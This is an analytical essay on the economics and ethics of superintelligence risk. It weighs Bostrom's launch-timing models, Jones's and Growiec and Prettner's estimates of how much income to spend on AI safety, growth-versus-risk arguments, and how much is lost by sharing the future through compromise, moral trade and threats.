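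A view Bostrom calls the "full cup" would instead justify much longer delays. On this view, dying before about seventy is a misfortune but living far beyond that adds little, so the young have a lot to lose from a risky launch and the old have little to gain. Bostrom rejects it, arguing that long lives seem unappealing now only because old age brings illness and loneliness. He cites a study of hospital patients over eighty, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. That is good evidence that old people value being alive, but weak evidence of how much anyone would value their nine-hundredth year.

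### Fast first, then slow

Bostrom's more elaborate models separate the time before developers have a system ready to deploy from any pause after that. Before the system exists, safety researchers have to work on weaker ones and guess what will carry over. Once it exists, they can test it directly and use its abilities in their work. He therefore assumes that safety progress during a pause would be very rapid for weeks or months, fast for about a year, slower for several years, and then almost nil.

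A short pause after the system is ready is usually worthwhile. In the basic model, when the risk is 10%, waiting another year is worthwhile only if it removes more than about two percentage points of risk. Halving the risk in that year would remove five points, which justifies waiting, but cutting it by a tenth would remove only one, which does not (own arithmetic). If most safety progress comes early in the pause, the best pause often lasts months or a few years.

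It can even be worth speeding up development before the system exists. As many lives are lost in a year spent at that stage as in a year spent afterwards, but the earlier year improves safety less. Bostrom would therefore spend less time on the first stage and more on the second, which he summarizes as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

He also models what happens when nobody knows how dangerous the finished system is. Its initial risk is equally likely to be any of seven values between 1% and 99%, and researchers run a new test each time their work has cut the risk by another fifth. A system with a 30% risk fails a test 30% of the time, so developers learn fairly little from one pass, but a very dangerous system will fail repeatedly. The best plan in this model is to launch early if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing.

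The argument for a late pause seems right as far as it goes, but whoever is in charge would have to stop just when the system is most valuable, and keep it safely contained while they study it. Bostrom himself says that the leading developer is only a small number of months ahead. If the late pause never happens, going fast in the first stage only produces a more dangerous system sooner.

The death rate during the wait might also change. Powerful but not yet superintelligent AI could make the world more dangerous, for example by helping people make biological weapons, which would favour a shorter pause. A breakthrough against ageing would favour a longer one. Bostrom calculates that if people became confident that ageing would slow by 90% within five years, waiting 50 years would carry less risk of death for them than waiting ten years does at current death rates.

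Some critics think this possibility deserves much more attention. Bostrom tests what would happen if death rates fell, but doesn't estimate how likely medicine is to achieve this in the next few decades without superintelligence. Others ask why he ignores cryonics, which means freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later. He agrees that progress in either field would be a good way to make longer delays acceptable. He also notes that almost nobody signs up for cryonics and that research on ageing has been slow so far.

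### How far Bostrom takes the result

Bostrom says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. It covers only the interests of people now alive and leaves out unusual considerations such as the moral status of digital minds. It also treats the launch date as something a person could freely choose, but nobody has full control over it, and trying to delay it could make things worse.

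He lists many ways that could happen. A pause that comes too early could use up public patience before the dangerous period begins. Work could move to less careful countries or into secret military programmes. If chips and algorithms kept improving during the pause, progress could be explosive when it ended. The organisation enforcing the pause might become tyrannical, or a temporary pause might become a permanent ban. All of these are possible, but he gives no probabilities, and we can hardly tell from the list whether a particular pause would be good or bad. He worries least about a leading developer using its own lead to pause, because such a pause ends when rivals catch up.

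If the basic model recommends waiting three years today, it will recommend two years when people run it again next year, even with a new population whose life expectancy is still 40 years. The rule is to launch once the risk falls to a certain level, and a year of safety work brings that level closer. One reader had suspected a different flaw, that the answer would be three years every time and the launch would be postponed forever.

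### Who gets left out

The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, is appalled by the paper. He first complains that it leaves out future generations, which is strange coming from Bostrom, who did so much to make people take them seriously. He also thinks the caveats let Bostrom deny responsibility. If people object to launching at a high risk, Bostrom can say he was only exploring one view, but policymakers may still take the numbers as advice.

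Häggström also argues that the models misrepresent what living people want. They count years and quality of life, but many people want other things, such as for humanity to continue after them. He thinks an average person would reject the whole idea of accepting some chance of everybody dying in 2030 for the prospect of living to a thousand. In his view, launching anyway, on the grounds that people are confused about what they really want, would be extreme paternalism. He asks for the informed consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population, and notes that Bostrom doesn't discuss consent.

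His point about preferences is hard to dismiss. People commonly care about what happens after they die, and a view that respects the wishes of living people should count that concern. Bostrom discusses people's concern for their children and grandchildren, which favours waiting. He thinks concern for parents and grandparents roughly cancels it, but that answer covers only relatives who are alive now.

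In an online discussion of the paper, Bostrom gave a more general defence. He thinks the person-affecting view may be one part of a more complex view, and that philosophers can make progress by studying one part at a time. He doesn't claim that the person-affecting view is correct or that he would endorse it overall. He added that governments come closer to serving their present citizens than to weighing all possible future people equally, since they spend far more on current services than on preventing distant harms. His critics replied that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction as long as everyone now alive does well.

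Under a strict version of the view, the model also gives no weight to the lives of children born next year, because they don't exist yet. But if a launch in ten years killed everyone, it would kill those children too. Most people who say they care only about the present generation presumably don't mean to leave them out.

Even a small concern for the future makes a much longer delay worth accepting. Suppose people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of later generations. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by a twentieth of its value each year, they would wait about 22 years instead of nine, which would lower the risk at launch from about 32% to about 16% (own arithmetic).

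### Would you kill 97% to save 3%?

Another objection starts from a footnote in which Bostrom says that the risk in his models can also stand for the expected *fraction* of people who die. In the launch-or-never model, a launch that is certain to kill 97% of humanity and give the remaining 3% a life of 1,400 years is therefore equivalent to one with a 97% chance of killing everyone. Most people would find the first launch monstrous. But the second is worse for anyone who cares at all about the future, because the 3% could have children and rebuild, whereas extinction leaves nobody. So, according to the objection, if the first launch is unacceptable, the second must be too.

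Bostrom answers that he never called a 97% risk acceptable. He claims only that, in his model, launching raises life expectancy at risks up to that level, and his later models include some of the factors it omits. He also thinks there may be a moral difference between killing a random part of the population and allowing technology to advance, even if the numbers are the same. He adds that although such a lottery would give everyone the same chance of survival beforehand, it would leave a terrible inequality between survivors and victims, which some people care about in its own right.

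The first answer is fair, but it only changes the number. Launching can still be the better choice in the later models at substantial risks, and a deal that certainly kills 32% of humanity is hardly easier to accept than one that kills 97%. The distinction between killing and allowing people to die is also weaker than it sounds, because developers who launch a system they believe has a one-in-three chance of killing everyone are actively imposing that risk on people who haven't agreed to it. The point about inequality is better. When everyone faces the same danger, no group is sacrificed for another, which may be why the gamble seems less cruel than the massacre even though it could kill everyone.

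Bostrom's models also treat death as the worst possible outcome. Several critics think a failed launch could be worse than death, for instance if a few people used obedient AI systems to dominate everyone else for ever. Anyone who takes this possibility seriously should tolerate less risk than the models imply, for the same reason that a negative c raised the break-even share.

### One per cent for every year

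People often express their attitude to delay as an exchange rate: the cut in risk that would justify one more year of waiting. For example, someone might accept a delay only if each year removes at least one percentage point of extinction risk. One critic of this rule points out that a society that applied it repeatedly, accepting a 1% risk of extinction every year in return for faster progress, would have a 63% chance of dying out within a century (1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63).

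The usual reply is that nobody would have to make this trade every year. If superintelligence arrives safely, it may cure ageing permanently, and then someone who wanted to live a thousand years would have no reason to take further risks. I think this reply works against the 63% figure if superintelligence is launched only once, but it fails if one dangerous technology follows another and people apply the same rule to each.

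Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Matthew Barnett disagree about how much existential risk is worth accepting to avoid a year of delay. Taking everything into account, Greenblatt would accept about 0.1 percentage points, mostly because he fears that a crisis during the delay could leave a less careful government in control of AI. If deaths during the delay were the only harm, he would accept about 0.002 points, because he gives great weight to the long-term future. He guesses that common-sense values would also support a figure closer to 0.1 points than to 1, while Barnett guesses that they would support one closer to 1.

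| Risk accepted to avoid a year's delay | Whose figure | Longest delay worth accepting to halve a 20% risk |
|---|---|---|
| About 2 points | Bostrom's basic model | 5 years |
| 1 point | Barnett, for common-sense values | 10 years |
| 0.1 points | Greenblatt, overall | 100 years |
| 0.002 points | Greenblatt, counting only deaths as a cost | 5,000 years |

*Own arithmetic; all rows except the first simply divide ten points by the rate.*

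Barnett supports his figure by pointing to how people behave. They spend far more on healthcare than on preventing extinction, they have fewer children than earlier generations did, and their governments leave debts to later taxpayers. Greenblatt replies that by the same test people barely care about dying of old age, since research on ageing gets very little funding. He thinks most people worry much more about whether their children will grow up than about living to 130. He therefore starts from the death rate of Americans in their thirties, about 0.25% a year, and roughly halves it to get 0.1%. Barnett answers that campaigns against smoking and air pollution are in effect campaigns against ageing, and Greenblatt partly concedes the point.

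Another participant thought that even 0.1 points was far too high, and that no government would knowingly accept a one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction to get advanced AI a year sooner. They thought society would endorse a figure nearer to 0.01 points. Greenblatt was less sure, because governments already live with large risks from nuclear weapons even though they could reduce those risks with some sacrifice. He also suspected that people judge creating a risk differently from failing to remove one.

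Greenblatt and Barnett also disagree about the facts, which may matter more. Greenblatt thinks a well-timed pause of five years or less could cut the risk by about half. Barnett doubts that even a long, well-timed delay would reduce it by more than a tiny amount, although he admits he has said little to justify this. If the initial risk is 20%, halving it over five years removes two percentage points per year of delay, which justifies the pause even at Barnett's rate of one point a year. If the same pause removed only a fifth of a point in total, it would not be worth it even at Greenblatt's overall rate of 0.1 points a year. Their different values lead to different answers only when a year of delay removes between 0.1 and 1 points, as it would if the initial risk were 2% and five years halved it (own arithmetic).

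Barnett and Greenblatt don't quite agree even about a delay that has no effect on the risk. Barnett thinks such a delay only postpones cures for people who need them. Greenblatt thinks that if launching would kill enough people on average, a common-sense view would be to delay indefinitely, just so that people could live out their normal lives. He puts the threshold somewhere between 5% and 20% of the population, far below 97%, though he is unsure and suspects most people would set it even lower.

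## How much income should society give up?

Societies can also spend money on safety, and governments already use the *value of a statistical life* to decide how much a lower risk of death is worth. Economists estimate this value from what people pay to avoid small dangers. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to remove a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying, they would together pay $10 million to prevent an average of one death. US agencies use about $10 million per life when they judge safety rules.

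In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) applies this figure to AI. At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person. That is more than the United States' annual gross domestic product (GDP) per head of about $85,000, but it would be a one-time payment to protect the rest of their lives. If the danger is ten or twenty years away, people could spread the cost and give up roughly 5–10% of their income each year. The calculation holds even if people place no value on future generations.

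Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. He admits that nobody has shown 4% to be the right amount. The pandemic was also short, and people could see others dying from it.

One reason to go above the $10 million figure is that extinction may be worse than the same number of separate deaths. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) suggests that people may accept a danger to themselves more readily than a danger to humanity, because their children can outlive them.

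### Jones's model

The $100,000 would be worth spending only if it removed the whole risk, which Jones's full model does not assume. In that model, people divide their income between consumption and safety for some years, then face a single moment of danger that either kills everyone or passes. The more they have spent on safety by then, the lower the risk, but each extra dollar reduces it by less. In the best plan, the last dollar spent on safety does people as much good as the last dollar spent on consumption.

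In the main case, the danger is ten years away and the risk starts at 1%. No amount of money can remove half of that risk, and each year's worth of GDP spent on safety halves the rest. Once people have spent X years' worth of GDP in total, the remaining risk in percentage points is:

0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5^X

The average person's remaining life is worth about 180 years of consumption ($10 million divided by $56,000). Jones finds that, at this value, people should spend 15.8% of GDP on safety every year, which would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

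Changing one assumption at a time gives answers from 5.9% of GDP, if money can remove only a fifth of the risk, to 29.5%, if future people count. The higher figure assumes only a modest concern for future people. Jones adds one future generation the size of the present one and gives each member twice as much remaining life as people have today, which triples the total loss at stake.

He also ran 10 million simulations with randomly chosen assumptions, including an initial risk between 0% and 2%. With no weight on future people, the average answer was 8.1% of GDP, and the answer was at least 1% in 65% of the simulations. In a third of them it was zero, because the risk was tiny or money did little to reduce it. With the modest weight on future people, the answer was at least 1% in 84% of the simulations.

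### Ten years of spending for one year's price

These answers look too high by Jones's own standard. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost the average American about $134,000 and lower their risk of death by a third of a percentage point. At $10 million per life, that reduction is worth about $33,000, or a quarter of the cost (own arithmetic).

The cause seems to be a units error. Jones measures the value of a life in years of income, but people in the model spend the chosen share of their income for ten years, and the formula includes the cost of only one year. With all ten years included, the first dollar spent in the main case buys about 42 cents' worth of safety, so the best amount to spend is zero. By a rough estimate, more than four-fifths of the simulations would also give zero (own arithmetic).

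| Initial risk | Jones's formula | Counting all ten years of cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15.8% | 0% |
| 1%, with modest weight on future people | 29.5% | 2.7% |
| 2% | 23.2% | 0% |
| 5% | 33% | 8.3% |
| 10% | 40% | 15.8% |

*Best share of GDP to spend on safety each year for ten years (right-hand column and last two rows: own arithmetic).*

The correction matters less to people who think the risk is well above 1%. If the risk is 10%, the median estimate in AI Impacts' latest survey, the corrected result is 15.8% again, because ten times the risk makes up for ten times the cost. Under the main case's other assumptions, spending at least 1% of GDP is right once the initial risk is above about 2.6% (own arithmetic). So Jones's conclusion still holds for many people who worry about AI, but he hasn't shown that it holds for someone who puts the risk at 1% and cares only about people now alive.

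### How fast does extra money lose its value?

A poor family gains more from an extra $10,000 than a rich one does. The curvature of utility, θ, measures how quickly the benefit of extra money shrinks as income rises. At θ = 1 (logarithmic utility), every doubling of income adds the same amount to wellbeing, so wellbeing can rise without limit. At θ = 2, every doubling adds half as much as the one before, so wellbeing approaches a ceiling, much as it does with satiable values. Growiec and Prettner say most estimates of θ from people's behaviour are above 1.

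In Jones's spending model, curvature discourages very large sacrifices, because each dollar matters more to people as they have less left to spend, but it also makes safety more valuable as people get richer. Suppose a year of life is worth 4.5 years of consumption today, which is what Jones's figure of 180 implies for someone with 40 years left. If incomes double, a year of life will be worth about 5.2 years of the new, higher consumption at θ = 1, and 10 years at θ = 2 (own arithmetic).

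Curvature matters far more to the decision whether to build the technology at all. In an earlier paper, *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), Jones asked what one-time risk of killing everyone would be worth taking for 10% annual economic growth. Suppose growth would otherwise be 1.75% and people discount the future by 3% a year. With logarithmic utility, they should accept a risk of up to about 35%, because each year of fast growth adds as much to their wellbeing as the last. At θ = 2, they should accept only about 8% (own arithmetic).

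But Jones also found that fairly large risks can be worth taking if AI helps people live longer, because extra years need not lose value the way extra money does. This is also why such high risks were acceptable in Bostrom's launch-or-never model.

Growiec and Prettner study a more extreme choice. A planner acting for humanity can keep growth at 1.75%, or let AI take over the economy and raise growth to 30%. The AI may be misaligned and kill everyone at once. With a 3% discount rate and θ = 1.5, the planner should accept this only if the risk is below 0.28%. With logarithmic utility, the limit is about 45%. If AI were certain to kill everyone at some later date, the planner would accept it only if at least 196 years of fast growth came first at θ = 1.5, or at least 42 years with logarithmic utility.

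The drop from 45% to 0.28% is so steep partly because of the high value assigned to being alive. The results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times as much as they would need for life to be better than death, which would put the break-even point at about a dollar a year. At θ = 1.5, this puts people within half a per cent of the highest wellbeing they could ever reach, so growth could add almost nothing to it. It also makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption (own arithmetic), around a hundred times the value that American agencies use.

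| Curvature | Highest risk worth taking, Growiec and Prettner | If a year of life is worth 4.5 years of consumption |
|---|---|---|
| θ = 1 (logarithmic) | 45% | 65% |
| θ = 1.5 | 0.28% | 20% |
| θ = 2 | 0.001% | 10% |

*Growth of 30% with AI and 1.75% without (right-hand column: own arithmetic).*

Curvature still matters a great deal in the right-hand column, but it no longer implies that AI must be almost perfectly safe. That conclusion depends on assuming that today's Americans are nearly as well off as anyone could be.

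### Giving up consumption for ever

Growiec and Prettner also calculate how much consumption people would give up every year, forever, to eliminate the risk. They do this only for logarithmic utility, because at higher values of θ the planner would either refuse to build the AI or give up nearly everything. People would give up 87.5% of their consumption to avoid a 10% risk of immediate extinction, and about 25% to avoid a 1% risk of immediate extinction and a further 1% risk fifty years later.

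With logarithmic utility, the fraction worth giving up to avoid an immediate risk p is:

1 − e^(−p(v + g/d))

Here v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, g is the growth rate and d is the discount rate. For a 1% risk alone, Growiec and Prettner's assumptions give about 19% of income. Setting v to 4.5 lowers this to 13%, and lowers the share for a 10% risk from 87.5% to 77% (own arithmetic). The choice of v therefore matters much less here than in the table.

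If the economy grew by 30% a year, giving up 87.5% of consumption forever would keep people only about seven years behind where they would otherwise have been. They would have an eighth of what they could have had, and an economy growing at that rate becomes eight times larger in about seven years (own arithmetic). If growth stayed at 1.75% a year, they would be about 119 years behind.

These percentages are the most that people would pay for complete safety. They aren't budgets, because Growiec and Prettner don't say how the money would remove the risk.

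### Can slower growth be more dangerous?

Slowing the economy also means giving up income, but it doesn't always make society safer. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) consider existing dangers, such as nuclear weapons. Suppose these carry a 0.1% risk of catastrophe every year until new inventions make them harmless. If that takes 100 years, the total risk is about 10%. If progress is twice as fast, it takes 50 years and the total risk is about 5% (own arithmetic). If progress stops, the annual risk never ends and a catastrophe eventually becomes certain.

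Wealth can make people safer too. If θ is above 1, people who grow richer gain less from extra goods and would lose more by dying, so they spend a larger share of their income on safety. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, the yearly risk rises at first, because new technologies are dangerous and people would rather consume than pay for protection. Later they spend enough on safety to reduce the risk, but it falls fast enough to give humanity a chance of surviving indefinitely only if θ is above 1.

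In the paper's worked example, the yearly risk today is 0.1% and the chance of long-term survival is 65%. Jumping ten years ahead would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points, and standing still for ten years would lower it by about as much. Even a complete ten-year halt would therefore improve the chance of survival if it cut the risk from AI by more than about one percentage point (own arithmetic).

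Their argument is also about speeding up everything at once. They give a case in which safety measures arrive on a fixed schedule while dangerous technology speeds up, and total risk rises. They accept that people may do more good by encouraging vaccines and discouraging the tools for making new diseases than by changing the overall pace. Similarly, a society could slow AI down while the rest of science carries on. Safety spending need not slow science at all, since it can direct researchers towards other goals, as *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) points out.

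The argument is weaker still if the danger comes from developing something new. In that case, launching superintelligence in 2030 instead of 2040 only takes the same risk sooner, and if rushing makes a launch more dangerous, faster growth increases the total risk. 2PM's business blog post *Strategy* (2026) calls the urge to slow down misguided, but the passage it quotes from a newer version of the paper includes this exception. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel evidently thinks that rushing AI is dangerous, since it gave a much higher chance of disaster if progress is rapid. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude in the newer version that the safest rate of growth is typically above zero and may be high. That is a good argument against permanent stagnation, but it doesn't show that AI should advance at its present speed.

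Another objection comes from the researcher Carl Shulman, whom a commenter quotes in a forum discussion of Aschenbrenner's earlier work, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*. He says the model treats safety policy as a single decision that the whole world makes for the common good. Rival governments don't decide that way, and they could grow much richer without becoming more careful.

### What the world spends now

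Actual spending on AI safety is tiny compared with any of these figures. Growiec and Prettner cite an estimate of about $50 million for 2020. Funding has grown quickly since then. According to the *ai safety funder bulletin*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the grantmaker Longview directed over $60 million in 2025, more than double the 2024 amount, and its published total rose by another $177 million in the first half of 2026. If Longview keeps up that pace and Macroscopic Ventures and the Survival and Flourishing Fund give what they plan to, the three funders will give nearly $500 million in 2026 (own arithmetic), though some of Macroscopic's money may go to other causes.

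That sum leaves out other grantmakers, governments and the safety teams inside AI companies. If the true total were five times as large, it would still be about 0.002% of world GDP. Spending 1% would mean over $1 trillion a year (own arithmetic), about as much as Goldman Sachs expects the world to invest in AI in 2026.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner warn that budgets like these understate how much people already give up for safety, because regulation also lowers their income. But regulation would have to cost several hundred times as much as all this research to bring the total near 1% of GDP.

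### Would the money buy safety?

Jones assumes that spending a year's GDP would remove half of the risk that money can remove. Nobody has measured this, and no past programme comes close to showing what trillions of dollars of safety research would achieve. He therefore tries values from 0% to 99%, which shows how much the answer depends on the assumption but not which value is right.

An easier question is how much safety the money would have to buy. One per cent of GDP for ten years costs each American about $8,500, so at $10 million per life it is worth paying if it lowers their risk of death by at least 0.085 percentage points. Counting only Americans now alive, an extra billion dollars is worth spending if it lowers the risk by about 1 in 3.4 million. In Jones's main case, it would lower the risk by only about 1 in 8 million, which is too little to justify the spending (own arithmetic).

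But his curve probably understates the value of the first few billion dollars. It spreads the gains smoothly over whole years of GDP, as if the first researchers on a problem were hardly more useful than the millionth. Growiec and Prettner cite an estimate that only about 400 people worldwide were working on AI alignment in 2022, and a field that small usually has good ideas that nobody has had time to try. If an extra billion dollars lowered the risk by even 1 in 10,000, that reduction would be worth about $340 billion to Americans alone (own arithmetic). There is therefore a strong case for spending several times as much as now, even for someone who doubts most of these models. Spending hundreds of billions a year is much harder to justify, because that depends on how useful the money would still be after the best ideas had funding.

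Spending on safety could also fail for reasons unrelated to research. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find that the danger depends on market structure and institutions as well as on technical problems. If a company responds to every safety improvement by moving faster, the risk may hardly fall. Jones raises the possibility of taxing AI chips to pay for safety research. Such a tax might lower the risk even if the research failed, because it would make racing more expensive.

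## How much is lost by sharing the future with people who hold other values?

A share of the future given to others still exists, and they will use it, whereas money spent on safety and years spent waiting are gone.

Suppose a party gives half the future to people with other values and expects whatever they do with it to be worthless. If the party's values are linear, it loses half of what it cares about. If they follow the satiable function s^0.1, it loses only 7%, and the person who is half satisfied by a millionth of the future loses about a millionth of what they care about (own arithmetic).

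The giver may like or hate what the recipients do with their share. Let u be the value to the giver of the recipients' use of a resource, relative to the giver's own use of it. Then u is 1 if they would use it just as well, 0 if their use is worthless, and negative if it does harm. A giver with linear values who concedes a share f loses f(1 − u) of the future's value.

| What the others do with their half | Loss with linear values | Loss with satiable values, s^0.1 |
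|---|---|---|
| 90% as good as the giver's own use | 5% | 0.5% |
| 20% as good | 40% | 5% |
| Worthless | 50% | 7% |
| Half as bad as the giver's use is good | 75% | 32% |
| As bad as the giver's use is good | 100% | 57% |

*Value lost by conceding half the future (own arithmetic). The last column assumes that harm counts in full, however much of it there is.*

For linear values, the break-even share likewise becomes (p − q) / ((1 − q)(1 − u)). Halving a 20% risk justified giving up at most 11.1% of the future when the conceded part was worthless. That limit rises to 22.2% if the recipients use their part half as well as the giver would, and falls to 5.6% if they do as much harm with it as the giver would do good (own arithmetic).

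Most people today would probably put u fairly high for most other people, since nearly everyone wants health, wealth and freedom. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that this agreement will last. Health and wealth help with almost any aim, so people with different aims agree on them while they are scarce. Once everyone has plenty, a life designed for the greatest possible pleasure may look very different from one designed to satisfy a person's preferences. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare moral views to people who set off from the same spot in different directions and are still close together after ten metres but far apart after a hundred miles.

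This is a good reason for someone with linear values to expect a low u. It matters much less to someone who would be glad to see any free and prosperous society elsewhere in the galaxy, even one with strange customs.

The table also measures losses against a guarantee of the whole future, which nobody can offer. If the alternative is an even chance of getting everything or nothing, a party with linear values loses nothing on average by taking half for certain. A party with the satiable function gets 93% of the possible value from the guaranteed half, compared with an average of 50% from the gamble (own arithmetic).

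### When there is more than enough

Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2016), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, argue that superintelligence could make the world so rich that being generous to everyone would take only a small share of its output. In one example, the economy grows until 5% of world output could give every person an income of $40,000 a year, with far better healthcare and entertainment than anyone has now. The world economy would have to double about six times to reach that point.

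An extremely rich country might give everybody else in the world an excellent life with a thousandth of its income, while the same share of a poor country's income would hardly matter to anyone. Whether the rich country gives 0.1% or 10% matters much less than whether it gives anything at all. Bostrom and colleagues call this small guaranteed generosity "epsilon-magnanimity", after the symbol mathematicians use for a tiny quantity. They illustrate it with a planner who cares mostly about people who like meat and only slightly about animals. As society gets richer, this planner eventually acts against factory farming, which a planner who doesn't care about animals at all would never do.

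Another argument for sharing is fairness. A girl in an Azerbaijani village who has never heard of AI is exposed to the risk of extinction like everyone else, so she should get part of the benefit. Sharing would also insure most people against losing out, since nobody knows who will build superintelligence first. Most people would rather be sure of running their own lives than have a 10% chance of running ten people's lives and a 90% chance of running none.

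Even a party with linear values could accept this. If it faces a 20% risk, conceding a thousandth of the future is worthwhile if that lowers the risk by at least 0.08 percentage points. Conceding 5% would have to lower it by about 4.2 points (own arithmetic).

It is less certain how much the recipients would benefit from a thousandth of the future. It gives the easily satisfied person 99.9% of what they could ever want, but someone with the function s^0.1 gets only half (own arithmetic). Bostrom and colleagues also limit the argument to values that meet little direct opposition and lose out only because resources are scarce. A small share can't satisfy people who want every country to follow their religion, or nobody anywhere to eat meat, because they care about how everyone else uses the rest.

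Carl Shulman has pointed out that most people have reason to fear any single unbounded ethical view gaining complete power. On such a view, more resources always make things better, without limit, so people who pursued it consistently would have a reason to use every solar system for it, including ours. People who hold a different unbounded view should worry about this as much as anyone, since they would also lose nearly everything.

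Suppose ten equally strong groups compete and the winner takes the whole future, so each has a 10% chance. If they share equally instead, a group with the satiable function gets 79% of the possible value for certain. A group with linear values gets 10%, the same as its average from competing (own arithmetic). So most of the groups might gain a lot from sharing, and even those with linear values would expect to lose nothing, unless they think their chances of winning are better than 10%.

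### Trading across moral disagreements

Parties that have divided the future can still trade with each other afterwards. *Moral Trade* (Ord 2015) describes exchanges that are possible only because people disagree about morality. In one example, Victoria is a vegetarian who wants to reduce animal suffering. Her friend Paul gives a tenth of his income to fight poverty and doesn't think animals matter. They agree that he will stop eating meat and she will give 1% of her income to the poor. Each makes a small sacrifice and thinks the world is better for it.

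People on opposite sides of an issue can still trade. Rebecca is about to give $1,000 to a campaign against gun control, and her colleague Christopher is about to give $1,000 to a campaign for it. If the campaigns are equally effective, the donations cancel out, so Rebecca and Christopher would both prefer that the $2,000 go to Oxfam, a charity they both like.

Rebecca and Christopher can both still prefer the deal even if they disagree a fair amount about the facts. Suppose each thinks their own side's campaigners are twice as effective as the other side's. From Rebecca's point of view, Christopher's $1,000 then cancels only $500 of hers, so the two donations together are worth $500 to her cause. She should still prefer to send the $2,000 to Oxfam if a dollar there does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar for her campaign. Christopher can reason in the same way.

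The same kind of exchange could reduce what parties lose by sharing the future. Suppose one party cares only about bliss and another only about wisdom, and each controls half of the resources. If each uses its half separately, each gets 50% of what it wants. If they can jointly create beings who are 90% as blissful and 90% as wise as possible, each gets 90%, and the loss from sharing falls from 50% to 10% (own arithmetic).

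Ord thinks the main obstacle is trust. Victoria needs to know that Paul has given up meat, and that he wouldn't have done so anyway. Receipts, inspections and deposits can help show that he has given it up. It is harder to establish what he would have done otherwise, because even Paul may not know. People might also start doing things others hate in order to be paid to stop.

There is little evidence of how well moral trade works on a large scale. In the American elections of 2000 and 2004, thousands of people used websites to swap votes with someone in another state. A later website, Repledge, would have matched opposing political donations and sent the money to charity, but it closed before anyone could trade. Politicians regularly exchange support for each other's bills, but they usually know each other and expect to meet again.

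### What a minority could buy

MacAskill and Moorhouse think that a minority could get much of what it values by trading with people who want different things. A millionaire who loves Roman coins might end up with most of the coins that show Julius Caesar, despite owning a tiny part of the world's wealth, because most of the other owners would rather have the money. Similarly, if most people want a pleasant civilisation in the Milky Way, and a small group of utilitarians wants as much happiness as possible anywhere, the majority could keep the Milky Way and let the utilitarians have the other galaxies, which would give both groups nearly everything they want.

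Groups could also trade because some want resources sooner than others, or are more willing to gamble on a distant galaxy that aliens may already have settled. Advanced AI might make such deals much easier by finding trading partners and writing contracts that nobody can break.

The utilitarians would have competitors, though, since other people may also want unlimited resources, for example to make more copies of themselves or to build shrines in their own honour. MacAskill and Moorhouse guess that people motivated to do good impartially are about ten times as common among those with roughly linear values as in the whole population. If one person in a thousand is such an altruist, and everyone with satiable values sells nearly all they own, the altruists' share of the future would rise tenfold, but only to about 1% (own arithmetic, assuming that everyone starts with the same amount and that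 the buyers all pay the same price).

Trade between the remaining groups, who all have linear values, would probably add little. For example, two religions that both think worship is the most important thing, but worship different gods, may have less to trade with each other than either would with environmentalists.

MacAskill once thought that the future, if humanity survives, would on average be worth less than 1% of what it could be. Because of arguments like these, he now estimates between 5% and 10%. On a linear view, then, trade gives some reason for hope, but sharing the future could still mean losing much of its potential value.

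### Threats and bans

If Bob cares a great deal about animals and Alice doesn't, Alice could offer to treat hers well in return for payment. Bob could decline that trade and be no worse off than before she offered it. But Alice could also threaten to mistreat far more animals than she would otherwise have kept, unless Bob pays her. Bob then loses either way, because he must give up resources that he would have used well or let her carry out the threat.

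Threats could destroy much of the future's value even if people rarely carried them out. Suppose people use 1% of all resources to carry out threats, and those resources do 50 times as much harm as they could have done good. The harm would then cancel about half of the future's value, and at 99 times it would cancel all of it (own arithmetic). Forethought adds that people with the best values may be the least willing to threaten others. They could lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody ever carried out a threat.

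A law against threats is the obvious remedy, but MacAskill and Moorhouse aren't sure that everyone would accept one or that it would last. They say they haven't studied the problem closely. Few people have published on it, partly because explaining how threats work could encourage them. If threats can be prevented, MacAskill and Moorhouse think compromise could produce a mostly great future on every kind of view they consider except the linear ones. They recommend trying hard to prevent threats, even if that requires some sacrifice.

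Even without making threats, a majority could stop a minority from getting what it wants. Suppose most people find digital minds distasteful and vote to ban them everywhere, but a few think that nearly all the best possible lives would be digital. The majority gains very little from the ban, although it deprives the minority of almost everything it wanted. The minority would gladly have given up resources in exchange for permission, but a ban that applies everywhere rules out that trade. A share of the resources is therefore worth much less if other people decide how everyone may use them.

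### Goods that everyone wants a little

Trade between two equal parties with linear values can at most double what each of them gets, since neither can get more than the whole. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026), which MacAskill wrote with Tom Davidson and Mia Taylor, describes a kind of trade that can produce much larger gains when there are many parties.

Suppose a million people each own a galaxy. Each would most like to fill it with simulations of themselves, and doesn't care about anyone else's simulations. Each also values creating flourishing civilisations, but only a thousandth as much per galaxy. Without an agreement, everyone fills their galaxy with simulations of themselves. If they all agree to create civilisations instead, each person gets a million galaxies' worth of something they value a thousandth as much, which makes them a thousand times better off.

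A person who owned all million galaxies and filled them with copies would still be a thousand times better off than that (own arithmetic). So joint projects make a small share far better than it would otherwise be, but not as good as having everything. The more people contribute, the more each of them gains.

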